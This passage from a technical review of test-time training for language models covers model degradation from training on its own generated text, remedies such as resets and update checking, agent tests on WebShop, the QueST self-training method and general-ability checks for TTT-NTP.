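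To test whether generated text is harmful in itself, Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model generate all the text and trained a second copy on it. The harm, H, fell by 98.3 per cent to 0.052 nats at 125 million parameters, and by 98.8 per cent to 0.073 nats at 760 million. The second copy still trained on generated text after every chunk, and in a similar experiment its weights moved further from their starting values than in the harmful loop. Training on real text moved the weights further still and improved the model, so how far they have moved is a poor warning sign of harm.

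The frozen model kept producing varied text, so this control doesn't show what happens once the text degrades. To test that, Luo and colleagues recorded a degraded stream and gave it to a model that had adapted to other books. Having the text in its attention window raised the model's loss by 1.61 nats, and training on it added another 2.27. A model can therefore suffer the same damage by training on another model's degraded output, and the loop matters because it produces such text.

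They also examined single updates. Just before an update, they made two identical copies of the model, applied the update to one and compared them. The table shows the average effect of keeping one update, depending on what the model had trained on before:

| Earlier updates on generated text | Change in loss on the chunk it trained on | Change in loss on the next real passage |
|---|---|---|
| None kept | −0.137 | +0.0045 |
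| On its own text | −0.035 | +0.0381 |
| On a frozen model's text | −0.145 | +0.0018 |

In every case, the update improved the model's fit to the text it was computed from but made new text harder to predict. When a model trained on its own text, one update raised the loss on new text by 0.006 nats near the start of the stream and by 0.113 nats near the end.

Sun and colleagues' theorem on aligned gradients identifies such a conflict between two losses as a risk. Human text comes with its own labels, unlike a photograph, so Luo and colleagues could compare the gradient from the generated chunk with the gradient from the next real passage. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It averaged about zero when the model had discarded its earlier updates and −0.1 when it had kept them. Updates tended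 to do more harm when the gradients were more opposed, with rank correlations between −0.50 and −0.79.

The damage is uneven, which the averages don't show. Luo and colleagues took passages from 24 generated streams and measured how much training on them raised the loss of other copies of the model. For passages from the end of the streams, the mean increase was 0.75 nats, but the median was only 0.006. All the increases above 0.5 nats came from four of the 24 streams, so a developer who inspected only a few streams could easily conclude that the method was safe.

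### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to reset the weights, as the single-image methods did after every photograph. In a long text, however, a reset also erases what the model has learned about the document. Luo and colleagues tested several remedies on the smallest model, in separate experiments, so the table gives the harm that remained as a share of the harm in the same experiment without the remedy:

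| Remedy | Harm remaining (%) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reset every 8 chunks | 6 | Loses 56 per cent of the gain from real text |
| Reset every 32 chunks | 64 | Leaves most of the harm |
| Real text in 10 per cent of slots, evenly spaced | 37 | Needs fresh real text |
| Real text in 20 per cent of slots, evenly spaced | 7 | Needs twice as much |
| Real text in 31 per cent of slots, evenly spaced | 6 | Needs three times as much |
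| Real text in 31 per cent of slots, in bursts | 60 | Leaves long stretches of generated text |
| Check each update on independent real text | 2 | Needs trusted text and two extra loss measurements per update |

The timing of resets and real text matters as much as the amount. When 33 real chunks were spread evenly, the model never generated more than three chunks in a row. When the same 33 arrived in bursts, it sometimes generated 12 in a row, and ten times as much harm remained. Interleaving real text keeps the benefit of training on it, so this method suits a system that regularly receives new documents, but not a model writing a long report by itself, which has no real text to interleave.

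The third approach, which Luo and colleagues call Settlement, holds each update back until it can be tested on a real passage. It keeps the update only if the model's loss on that passage is no higher with the update than without it. The final gap was 0.07 nats at 125 million parameters and −0.02 at 760 million, and neither is clearly different from zero.

On generated streams, Settlement accepted only 22 of 936 updates in the smaller model and 18 of 312 in the larger one, so it nearly stopped training on generated text. It can still select useful updates, because on a stream of real text it accepted 89 of 113 and gained 0.053 nats, slightly more than the 0.045 gained by accepting every update.

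Many small updates in a similar direction can each improve a model but move its weights much too far when added together. In one variant, Luo and colleagues tested each update separately on real text, always against the same starting weights. All 113 passed, but applying them all left the model 1.09 nats worse than if it had never trained. Settlement avoids this by testing each update on top of those it has already accepted.

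If the software knows which text the model generated, a simpler option is to train only on the rest. With correct labels, this gave a slightly lower loss than Settlement, 3.807 against 3.820. Settlement did clearly better once 39 per cent of the labels were wrong, as might happen if users paste in a lot of AI-written text. Settlement did just as well when every label was wrong, even though it uses the labels to find real text for its checks.

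Excluding generated text doesn't work for an agent that is supposed to learn from its own actions. Luo and colleagues tested such an agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop where it has to find and buy a product that matches a description. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B on the agent's own choices. Without updates, the agent matched the description exactly in 16.0 per cent of tasks. Keeping every update lowered this to 10.5 per cent, although the average score with partial credit rose from 0.33 to 0.44. Keeping only updates that raised the reward on validation tasks gave exact matches in 18.5 per cent of tasks, but Luo and colleagues did not ensure that the validation tasks differed from the final test tasks.

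A second test used a much larger agent, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that carried out household tasks through text commands. Without updates, it completed 86.8 per cent of 134 tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. When it trained on its own actions and kept every update, it completed none of them in two of three runs. Halving the size of the updates did not change the result in those two runs.

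Checking the updates prevented these collapses but added 480 attempts to a stream of 274 tasks. About every 25 tasks, or 12 times in a run, the current model and the candidate each attempted 20 validation tasks. Overall success with these checks was between 83.2 and 83.8 per cent, compared with 82.1 per cent for an agent that never trained. With three runs, Luo and colleagues don't claim a reliable gain.

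Giving repeated tokens less weight in the update takes less compute, and a method for agents called aTTT does this. When Luo and colleagues tried it on their text streams, 54 per cent of the harm remained. Repetition is a symptom of the decline, and suppressing it doesn't stop the model from learning other patterns that fail on new text.

### Practice problems that miss the point

A model can also generate training text deliberately. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) proposes QueST, in which the model generates five problems similar to a given question, along with solutions, trains an adapter on them and then answers the original question. The base model generates all five problems before the first update, so the arrangement resembles the frozen generator. QueST discards the adapter before the next question, so errors can't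 build up from one question to the next.

QueST raised the average accuracy of six models by 5.8 to 7.2 points over seven collections of mathematics problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base went from 53.4 to 68.6 per cent. Only a small part of that gain came from test-time training. When Song and colleagues left out the adapter but still used the five practice problems, accuracy was 66.6 per cent, so the weight update added two points, or ten problems.

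Song and colleagues also examined cases where the method failed. One question asked how many different values parentheses can produce from

2 · 3 · 4 · 5 + 1

The answer is four: 121, 122, 126 and 144. To find them all, a solver has to try the possible positions of the parentheses systematically. The five practice problems, which had the same wording with other numbers, such as 3 · 5 · 2 · 6 − 1, did not teach the model to do this. After training, it still found only 121 and 144 and answered two.

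In another case, the model was calculating the angle between two vectors, each of length 3√6. It multiplied the lengths and got 18 instead of 54, which made the cosine −1.5. The model wrote that a cosine can't be below −1 and that it would correct the error, but then repeated the same calculation several times. Its final answer was 180 degrees, but the correct angle is 120. Song and colleagues attribute this to the practice solutions, which contained only successful reasoning and so gave the model no examples of finding and fixing a mistake.

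Neither failure depends on a feedback loop, so a frozen generator or a reset wouldn't prevent either one. The first failure resembles the narrowness of Nguyen and Trinh's synthetic grid puzzles. Checking the update on independent problems might catch it, but a user with a single question has no solved problems of the right kind to check against. For future work, Song and colleagues suggest letting the model keep its updates from one question to the next, but acknowledge that errors could then accumulate.

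### Checking general ability

Adapting a model to long documents may make it worse at something else. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) looked for such losses in four existing language models. They first trained each model further on long documents to prepare it for their method, TTT-NTP. At test time, TTT-NTP uses up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt to calculate a change to some feed-forward weights, generates the answer with the changed weights, and then restores the original ones.

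They measured the use of long contexts with RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks such as finding facts hidden in a long text. For general ability, they averaged five tests of knowledge and common sense:

| Model | RULER, change in points | General ability, change in points | Largest drop on a general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9 | +0.3 | 0.1, MMLU (school and professional subjects) |
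| Mistral-7B | +3.0 | −1.0 | 3.8, HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) |
| Qwen3-4B | +4.1 | 0.0 | 1.0, ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +2.9 | +0.5 | 0.3, ARC-Challenge |

The results for three of the models support Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement on long contexts comes with no measurable loss of general ability. Mistral, however, lost 3.8 points on HellaSwag, more than it gained on RULER. Most of that loss doesn't show in its average because it improved slightly on two other tests. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest and largest models both improved on average.

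The test also seems to cover only the preparatory training, since Ouyang and colleagues describe evaluating the "trained backbone", the model after that training, and mention no test-time updates in this part of the study. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model answers other questions while it holds a document in its weights. Test-time updates can do damage. When Ouyang and colleagues calculated them with the simpler rule from the preparatory training, Llama scored 12.6 per cent on RULER, compared with 55.8 per cent for the original model.
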